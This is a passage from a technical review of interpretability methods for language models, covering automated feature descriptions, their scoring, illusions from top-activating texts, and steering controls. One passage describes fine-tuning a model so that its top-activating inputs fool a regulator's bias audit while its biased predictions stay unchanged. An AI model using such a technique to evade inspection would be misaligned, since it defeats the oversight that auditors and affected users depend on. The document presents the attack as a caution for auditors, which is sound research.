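The second row shows why EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall. Researchers usually run it mostly on passages where the feature is strongly active, and on those the broad description looks perfect. Fuzzing has the same weakness when it uses only active passages. Detection includes inactive passages, but few random ones contain near misses such as "bus stop", so a description that is too broad can still score well if the inactive passages are random text. EleutherAI proposed taking near misses from passages that activate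 features with similar decoder vectors, though its first attempt did not fully account for features that are active together.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also had people rate how well descriptions of 81 features fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

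### Top passages or the whole range

If the strongest activations of the "stop" feature all happened to follow "don't", an explainer given only the top passages would describe the feature too narrowly, as "stop" after "don't". Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of passages shown to the explainer affects its descriptions, using more than 500 SAE features. They scored each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten of the active passages taken from each tenth of the activation range.

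Descriptions written from only the top passages were concise and specific. They were better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed many of the weaker active ones and had lower average detection and fuzzing scores. Descriptions written from passages across the whole range covered more of the weaker activations, but some were too broad to be informative. If the researchers had tested only on top passages, they would not have found that the top-only descriptions missed weaker activations. Choi and colleagues' test has this limitation because it uses the top 20 passages and five random ones. They acknowledge that their descriptions may not fit a neuron's weaker activations.

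How much this matters depends on how much the model relies on weak activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which supports describing the two extremes first. But a small average increase in loss can hide a large effect on a particular behaviour, and Choi and colleagues found behaviours that depended on activations outside the top range.

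### From 2023 pipelines to research agents

The descriptions by Bills and colleagues had an average simulation score of 0.151. A year later, Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. These neurons can have negative activations because their activation is a product:

activation = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z)

Here z is the input to the MLP, w₁ and w₂ are fixed vectors, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor works as a gate, and when it is open, the second factor determines the sign. The team therefore collected the highest and lowest passages separately and wrote a description for each end. For one neuron, the lowest passages mentioned Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while the highest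 included "east coast" and the "eastern sierra". The two ends are related, but a single description of all the passages could easily have missed the contrast.

On 100 of the neurons, the automated descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who read the same passages and could revise each description after seeing its score. The researchers had trained their scorer on automated descriptions, which might have favoured those descriptions. But the automated descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, when an ordinary language model was the scorer. Changing the scorer lowered the score of the same descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38, so better descriptions can't account for all of the rise from 0.151 in 2023.

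Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, have since used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it, rather than relying on a single reading of passages. In the first of three tests of the descriptions, a judge model used them to distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text contains few passages that resemble the ones in which a neuron fires but don't activate it, so this result is weaker evidence about precision than about recall.

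The second test measured how simulated activations affect the model's predictions. Switching a neuron off makes those predictions worse. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This measure is better than a correlation in one respect, because an error in a simulated activation counts for more where the model depends on the neuron. In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

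Another recent agent works on single activations and needs no training. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave it a database of 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each stored with the text around its token. To interpret an activation a, the agent runs a corpus search with a itself as the direction and retrieves the stored activations that score highest along it. The agent guesses a theme from the retrieved texts and averages the activations that fit it into a vector u. It then removes the part of a that lies along u, much as Sofroniew and colleagues removed unrelated components from their emotion vectors, and searches again. It accepts the theme only if the new results no longer contain it. In one case the agent started from music in general and found separate themes for artists, charts and radio, and production credits. It can also write texts that resemble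 the retrieved ones but lack the suspected theme, and use them as near misses when it builds u.

Balasubramanian and Feizi had the agent name the five main concepts in a passage's average activation. The passages were summaries of US congressional bills and paragraphs from Wikipedia. As judged by a language model, the agent covered 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as a method based on SAE features, and 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. At first the database had few legal documents, and no stored text came close to the subject of the bills. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this. Any description based on extreme texts depends on its corpus in the same way, but gaps in a searchable database are easy to fill.

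### How far to trust a single score

Scores for individual features can change a lot when researchers repeat the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this for SAE features in two models by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. It used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. This is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the differences between features don't persist. The results for Apertus-8B, the larger model, were as follows.

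| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which active passages they drew | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| The corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| The explainer model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, but drawing new passages almost completely changed which features scored well. Some of the effect of changing the corpus may be real, since a feature for code should score badly on Wikipedia. That reason is less convincing for two collections of general web text, yet scores were unstable between those too. Fuzzing scores depended heavily on wording, so fuzzing is risky to use alone, even though it agreed best with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test.

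Averages over many features were much steadier. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Scores can therefore be useful for comparing two ways of writing descriptions even when they are poor evidence about one feature.

Choi and colleagues found more stable scores for single neurons. When they tested 100 descriptions on a second set of passages, the new scores were only 0.04 lower on average and correlated highly with the original ones. Corpus size may explain part of the difference. Choi and colleagues drew their top passages from billions of tokens, whereas van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus, and a sample of that size may contain few strong examples of a rare feature. Repeating the test with new passages is the most direct way to check whether a score is stable.

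### What descriptions of inputs leave out

A description can predict activations well and still omit what the direction does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common apart from this effect on the output. Choi and colleagues' automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron has this effect when its activation is negative, so a researcher who read only its highest-scoring passages would miss these cases.

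In other cases, the inputs show hardly any pattern. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, which the explainer could not explain. The feature promotes tokens including "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer produced a sensible description once it had this list. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between the fuzzing scores of input descriptions and how well output descriptions predicted the effect of changing the feature. Some features that look uninterpretable from their top passages may therefore be easy to describe by their effects.

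Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for an explainer:

- **Top passages**, as in the usual pipeline.
- **Vocabulary projection**, the output-matrix check that Sofroniew and colleagues used on their emotion vectors. It lists the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most.
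- **Token change**, which runs the model on 32 random prompts with the feature set to a high value and lists the tokens whose output scores change most.

One of their features is active in sentences about business and finance and promotes words about war. Together, these two observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", while either one alone gives only part of the meaning.

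They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. Even a description that is much too broad could pass this test. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

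Descriptions from top passages generally did better on the input test, and those from the two output methods, vocabulary projection and token change, did better on the output test. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from top passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. The output test is noisy, but the same pattern appeared across several models and thousands of features. Vocabulary projection did worse in early layers, which affect the output less directly, and the output methods don't suit features that are hard to express in words, such as a token's position in the text.

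Combining the sources gave the best results overall. In Gemma, combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence together generally worked better on the input test, while joining separately written descriptions worked best on the output test. The researchers also read 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests, one written from top passages and one from vocabulary projection. The two were similar in 41% of pairs and had no clear relation in 13%. In 23% they covered different parts of a combined meaning, and in another 23% the description from vocabulary projection was a more general version of the one from top passages. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise choose neurons by combining their top passages, automated descriptions and effects on the output.

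Output methods can also find inputs that a corpus search misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features that had no active passages in a public database and used their promoted and suppressed tokens to write prompts for them. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. For most of the features that activated, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker and a single token, so it is unclear what these features do in ordinary text.

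## How the extreme texts can mislead

The texts that score highest and lowest on a direction are a tiny and unusual part of a corpus. They often resemble each other for reasons unrelated to what the direction represents, which can lead a reader or an explainer model to the wrong meaning. Simple calculations show how this happens, and researchers have found similar effects in real models.

### Three effects of selecting extremes

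If the scores of a million texts follow a normal distribution, about ten texts will score more than 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, whether the direction was carefully built to represent sadness or is a list of random numbers. In both cases the ten texts may well have something in common, because models give similar texts similar activations. If a cricket report happens to score very high on a random direction, other cricket reports probably do too.

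Weak correlations look strong in the extreme texts. Suppose a direction tracks formality, and formal texts in the corpus tend to be a little longer, so the score has a correlation of 0.3 with length. Over the whole corpus, the score explains only 9% of the variation in length. But if score and length follow a joint normal distribution, texts that score 4 standard deviations above the mean are on average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations longer than the mean. About 90% of them are longer than the average text, and about 90% of the texts that score 4 standard deviations below the mean are shorter. Someone who read both ends could easily conclude that the direction measures length.

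*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which presents a method for breaking activations into features, gives an example from a Llama model. One feature corresponds to the presence of the word "a" in the prompt, but its highest-scoring inputs are about helping students with their homework. This is one of three hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

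A rare type of text can also fill both ends of a ranking. Suppose a corpus is 99% prose and 1% computer code. Scores average zero for both, so the direction doesn't separate code from prose on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for prose and 2 for code. The expected numbers in a million texts are as follows.

| Score | Prose | Code | Share that is code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 31 | 228 | 88% |
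| Between −1 and 1 | 675,900 | 3,800 | 0.6% |
| Below −4 | 31 | 228 | 88% |

If activations for code vary more than those for prose along most directions, code will dominate both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts for most directions, including random ones. A reader who saw the top list would think the direction is about code, and after finding more code at the bottom, might look for a contrast between two kinds of code.

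### One direction, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran into these problems in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), when they tried to interpret BERT, an older Google language model that represents text but isn't designed to generate it. They took BERT's final-layer vector for each of 624,712 sentences and ranked the sentences along its 768 coordinates. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they are directions in activation space, not hidden units in an MLP.

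A neuron's apparent meaning depended on which of the four corpora the team searched. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described a historical event. Those from novels described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list was consistent enough to support a confident label, but the three labels were unrelated.

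To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus it came from but not how the team had chosen the sentences.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number fitting a pattern |
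|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Drawn at random | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The top sentences for neurons show patterns much more often than random sets of sentences do, but no more often than the top sentences for random directions. A pattern in a neuron's top ten is therefore almost no evidence that a coordinate of BERT's final layer has a special meaning. The top sentences do resemble each other, but it is a mistake to attribute the resemblance to the direction.

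In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it didn't correct for the large number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this with reports that probes, SAEs and other methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Repeating an analysis on a network with random weights shows whether a finding depends on what the model learned, and repeating it with a random direction in the trained network shows whether the finding depends on the particular direction.

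Bolukbasi and colleagues explain their result with three ways in which a model could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- **Global.** Sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves along a direction, from any starting point.
- **Dataset-level.** The same is true, but only in the region of the space that one corpus occupies.
- **Local.** Sentences about mathematics cluster together, but there is no direction along which they steadily become more common.

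A direction can rank mathematical sentences highest for several reasons, but its meaning carries over to other corpora only if it represents a global concept. BERT places the four corpora in largely separate regions, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The top sentences for one direction therefore come from a different region for each corpus, and each region has its own theme.

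The team tested for global concepts by splitting each corpus into five equal groups by score and counting how often particular words appeared in each group. In any single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so BERT does have some global directions, but most trends in one corpus don't hold in all of them.

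A rare type of text can also crowd the top lists, as happened with the Quora questions. The 1% of questions that lay farthest from the others took 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Dividing each vector by its length generally left the top sentences unchanged, so switching to cosine similarity wouldn't have solved this. The illusion also persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of questions, so outliers can't be the whole cause.

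The study covers one model and mainly its last layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. The problem could affect any direction whose top texts come from a single source. For example, the features that Tam found in congressional tweets could be dataset-level. A feature whose top tweets attack the Biden administration might pick out something different in novels or scientific papers.

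### What the middle of the range can reveal

The top texts can also fail to show a property that the model uses. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) built such a property into the training data of an image classifier. The classifier had to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could partly rely on position to identify the shape.

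The researchers then ranked test images by the network's score for "square". The six highest-scoring images were all large squares, and their positions showed no sign of the shortcut. But of six images drawn at random from those scoring around zero, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Position probably matters most when the evidence from the shape is weak, and makes little difference in images with extreme scores, where that evidence is strong.

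Measuring accuracy wouldn't have exposed the shortcut either, because at this level of bias the network did slightly better on unbiased test images than one trained without the bias. Six images are a very small sample, and the researchers knew what to look for. Still, when they retrained classifiers of real photographs on images from the middle of the range, the classifiers became more accurate on groups of images that didn't fit the shortcut.

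*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit in a network its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and what those values are. If they guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every other input, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help. A second theorem shows that, for most of the kinds of function that the first covers, the extremes don't even guarantee a correct guess about whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

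Two neurons can respond to different things and still have the same extreme texts. For example, a neuron that responds to finance and one that responds to things falling could both be most active on "Shares fell sharply on Monday" and least active on "We ate lunch early". But "Apples fell from the tree" would activate the falling neuron strongly and the finance neuron weakly.

The theorems show that the extreme texts alone can't guarantee a correct interpretation of a direction. They concern the worst case and don't imply that trained networks usually behave that way. Someone who interprets a direction also normally sees dozens of texts, not just two.

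Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that deceive this kind of analysis, but the deception affected images generated to maximise a unit's activation and left the response to ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that the top-ranked photographs can be manipulated too. They fine-tuned an image classifier, AlexNet, to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

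α × (attack loss) + (1 − α) × (maintenance loss)

The attack loss penalizes strong activation of a unit by its original top images, and the maintenance loss penalizes changes in the network's predictions. In one layer, new images replaced all the original top images that the paper shows, while the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%.

In another version of the attack, a company wants to hide its model's bias from a regulator who inspects top images. It fine-tunes the model so that those images look fairer while the predictions stay as unfair as before. Both attacks need someone who can alter the model and wants to deceive, and Nanfack and colleagues tested them only on image networks. Still, the attacks are a reason not to rely on top examples alone when auditing a model whose developer might have something to hide.

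### Word associations behind a labelled direction

Labels rule out some of these mistakes, but a labelled direction can still track something that accompanies the label, most obviously vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by repeating several published analyses with static word embeddings instead of a language model's activations. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz represented each passage by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order and context.

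One of the analyses was Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotions. Barenholtz used new stories about 12 emotions, which another model had written from the same prompt. The averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing. The writer was not allowed to name an emotion, but the stories evidently still contained plenty of related words. The averaged word vectors also recognised emotions in human writing. Their AUROC on Reddit comments was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 when Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym.

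Top passages can't show whether a direction tracks desperation or only its vocabulary, because both kinds of direction would rank stories about evictions and pawn shops highest. Steering results and graded tests, such as the Tylenol test, can distinguish the two, and Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't explain either kind of evidence.

In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found that the similarity between directions for pain and fear in language models depended on which control texts they subtracted to build the pain direction. When the controls included frightening texts, the cosine similarity was only 0.12, which suggested that the models represent pain separately from fear. But subtracting frightening texts removes much of what pain and fear share, and with neutral controls the similarity rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static word embeddings,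 so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

Probes predicted geography much better from language models than from word vectors. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark had trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Barenholtz measured performance with R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. Probes reached 0.87 on Llama-2-7B and 0.50 to 0.59 on averaged word vectors. Much of the difference came from putting places in the right country. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 even for Llama.

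Barenholtz also listed the words whose vectors were most similar to the names of places at each end of the map. The eastern end had British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", the western end had American universities such as Purdue, and the southern end had tropical and African terms such as "dengue" and "mozambican". The northern end mixed "theorem" with "xerox", and Barenholtz declined to interpret it. This was sensible, because the listed words are the most extreme of 15,923 candidates and some would look striking by chance.

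The geographical probes also show that a probe can score well on familiar data and fail elsewhere. When Barenholtz split the places at random, a Llama probe reached an R² of 0.89 for both latitude and longitude. When it had to predict places on a continent absent from its training data, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average position every time. A probe that had learned a real map should do better than that, even though this test often requires it to extrapolate beyond the coordinates it has seen. Sofroniew and colleagues' rejected emotion probe failed in a similar way when they moved it from generated dialogues to natural documents.

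### Whether neurons have one meaning

Top texts can also make a unit look more polysemantic than it is. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated roles, and the usual evidence is a mixed list of top texts. Such neurons seemed common, which is one reason the field turned to SAEs. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that similarly few of them are enough to account for what a model does on a given input. This finding does not settle whether each neuron has one meaning.

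In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles and asks what each one does. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seemed mixed had grown from one job into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron's top texts might think it had two unrelated jobs.

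Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When it seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. The figure therefore measures how often one label covers a pole's stronger activations, as judged with imperfect tools.

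Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons' outputs instead. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so its contribution can vary only in size and sign. They found that this contribution contained two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result concerns the meaning of a neuron's contribution at a given moment, so a neuron could still respond to inputs with nothing in common, as the "John" neuron does.

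Goodfire's companion paper to Cammarata's essay, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, groups a neuron's activations by which other neurons cause them and which neurons they affect. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron that responded to Colorado also had a rare second group for tornadoes, which a short list of top texts could easily miss.

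These findings don't contradict the BERT study, although Shone and Dunlap list it among the reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of BERT's final vectors, while the 2026 work is about hidden units in MLPs. The BERT result bears more directly on the residual-stream directions that researchers build from labelled texts. But it does raise the question of whether the newer work's labels would hold in other kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks Goodfire which documents it used and suggests testing the method on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

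The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had found that loss rose by 2.9% when they switched off weak activations. inneratom-ai took that rise as a limit and measured what share of its neurons each of 23 open models has to keep for each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of comparable models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

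Goodfire tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. Neurons in an expert look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this test on Goodfire's model, where the router's choices depend less on which token it is sorting.

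Neither finding shows that individual neurons have several meanings. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, explaining a single prediction in the largest Gemma model could still involve hundreds of thousands of descriptions. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure, which for now is supported mainly by Goodfire's own audits.

### Checks against a misleading list

The BERT study suggests repeating every ranking in several corpora that differ in subject and style. Separate lists for each corpus are better than one combined list, because a single corpus can fill most of the combined list. If the lists suggest different meanings, the direction may have only a dataset-level meaning, or the right description may be more abstract than any one list's theme. If the lists agree, a stricter test is to write a description from one corpus and see how well it predicts scores in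 another.

Ranking the same texts along random directions shows how clear a pattern has to be to count as evidence. Without this comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues could have reported that 80% of their neurons had a clear pattern, which would have looked like a strong result. Random directions are also a standard control in steering experiments. For a difference-of-means direction or a probe, a closer control is to shuffle the labels, rebuild the direction and rank the corpus again. The ranking can also be compared with one from static word embeddings. If a direction built from them puts much the same texts at the top, the list is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

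The middle of the range is useful because exceptions are more common there. In the example of formality and length, only about 10% of texts at 4 standard deviations are shorter than average, compared with about 38% at 1 standard deviation. A reader who samples the middle will soon find short texts that score fairly high, which is evidence against the idea that the direction measures length. The rare code from the earlier example is almost absent from the middle. Sampling from the whole range is safer than sampling only around zero, because the zero point depends on which mean the researcher subtracted.

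Finally, whoever labels the lists shouldn't know which ones come from the direction under study. Annotators in the BERT study differed widely even when blinded, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set, so it's worth having at least two people judge each list. Researchers can test an explainer model the same way, by giving it lists from random directions and sets of random passages and counting how often it confidently describes a pattern.

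## Testing an explanation by changing the activations

A description of a direction can fit the texts in several corpora and still be wrong about what the direction does inside the model. Ranking texts shows which properties go with a high score, but not whether later layers use that score. To test this, researchers change the activations along the direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

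### Directions that sort texts without affecting the output

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Ranking inputs by h₁ or by h₃ sorts them by x, so someone who only read the top and bottom inputs couldn't tell the two units apart. But changing h₁ does nothing to the output, because h₁ isn't connected to it, while the output depends entirely on h₃ because h₂ is always 0.

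The MLPs of real models can contain directions like h₁. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix turns their activations into an output of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on that output, and a direction entirely within them could still rank texts well. A direction in the residual stream is less likely to have no effect, because every later layer takes the stream as input, but those layers may respond only weakly to a particular direction.

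A direction can also affect something narrower than its label suggests. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models on questionnaires about risk and on risky tasks. The directions that changed the models' answers about their own risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed their behavior in the tasks. A direction whose highest-scoring texts are all about taking risks might therefore change only the questionnaire answers.

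### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + c·v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length makes c the size of the change. A positive c moves the activation towards the high end of the ranking, and a negative c moves it towards the low end. If the description is right about the direction's effect, a positive c should give the output more of the property it describes.

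Removal takes away whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With v̂ = v/‖v‖,

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Removing the component along v gives every text a score of zero on v, so the model can no longer use differences in that score. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment component, accuracy on film reviews fell. Steering with a negative c differs because it subtracts the same amount from every text's score and can push scores far below those of any real text.

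Swapping, or activation patching, gives one text the score of another. If the first text has activation h and score s, and the second has score s′, the first text's new activation is h′ = h + (s′ − s)v̂. This keeps the score within the range of real texts, but the activation as a whole may still be unlike any the model normally computes.

Removing a direction shows whether the model relies on it for ordinary inputs, but the test can miss the direction's role if other parts of the model do the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Some components become active only after a researcher disables another one. If removing a direction changes nothing, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that the direction has no role.

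### Controls for steering

Steering at a single strength can be misleading, because a weak push may do nothing and a strong one may make the model's output incoherent. The right range also differs greatly between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of residual-stream activations at one layer in each of three models and found about 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B, 772 for Gemma-2-2B and 35 for Llama-3.1-8B. A push of length 100 would therefore be slight in Qwen and overwhelming in Llama. Testing both signs matters too, because the low end of a direction may have its own meaning.

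Adding random directions shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. The random change has to be the same size as the one being tested, which can require a different c. For example, adding three perpendicular vectors of length 1 makes a change about 1.7 times as large as adding one of them.

The output also has to remain coherent, because otherwise a change in behaviour may only reflect damage to the model. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) reports that steering tends to make models perform worse, often by a lot, and recommends measuring this decline with small versions of standard benchmarks and by testing how well the model predicts good text.

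A steering vector can work on average and still fail on individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual samples. Steering worked better on datasets where the activations of positive and negative examples were further apart. A direction that sorts texts well is therefore a better candidate for steering, but it may still fail. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) addresses the same problem, that one vector can work on one sample and fail on the next.

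### A feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer"

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used these controls to test labels based on top texts. They collected Qwen's answers to open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" and looked for SAE features active on them. One feature's top answers usually began "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If that label described the feature's effect, adding the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer.

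They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled twelve answers to each at five strengths. An answer counted as a disclaimer if it contained a phrase such as "as an AI". They also measured how varied the vocabulary was compared with unsteered answers, and counted an answer as intact if it had varied vocabulary and never repeated a sequence of five words.

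| Strength c | Answers with a disclaimer | Word variety, relative to c = 0 | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers became less common in both directions. At +500 the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". The rate of words typical of this style rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. At +1000 the output became repetitive.

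The vocabulary clearly changed at +500, but only 12 of the 96 answers were intact. Many of the others repeated phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination. A standard detector, which looks for very short answers, a word repeated six times in a row, or long runs of one character, found no problem in any of the 96. A study that relied on this detector would have wrongly reported that the second voice was fully coherent.

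Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with two other features and measured how often answers to six prompts contained philosophical words. With a feature labelled "humans creating art", the share rose from 0% at −1000 to 50.0% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then slipped to 91.7% at +1000. This is roughly what one would expect if more steering simply produced more of the same effect. With a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1000. At +1000, 88.9% of the answers were word loops or nonsense, so this fall came from the breakdown of the model's output, unlike the similar-looking fall in disclaimers.

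Gemma gave a cleaner result. On three open-ended prompts, 97.2% of its unsteered answers contained a disclaimer, and 5.6% were written mainly as "we". Steering at −200 along a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers to 61.1%, and all 36 answers were written as "we". Word variety was 0.98 of normal, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but the percentages imply that 22 of the 36 answers contained both. The effect is real, though it looks more like a change of grammatical person than a switch from one behaviour to another. It also came from negative steering, and an SAE feature has no negative activations, so a list of the feature's most active texts could not have covered this case.

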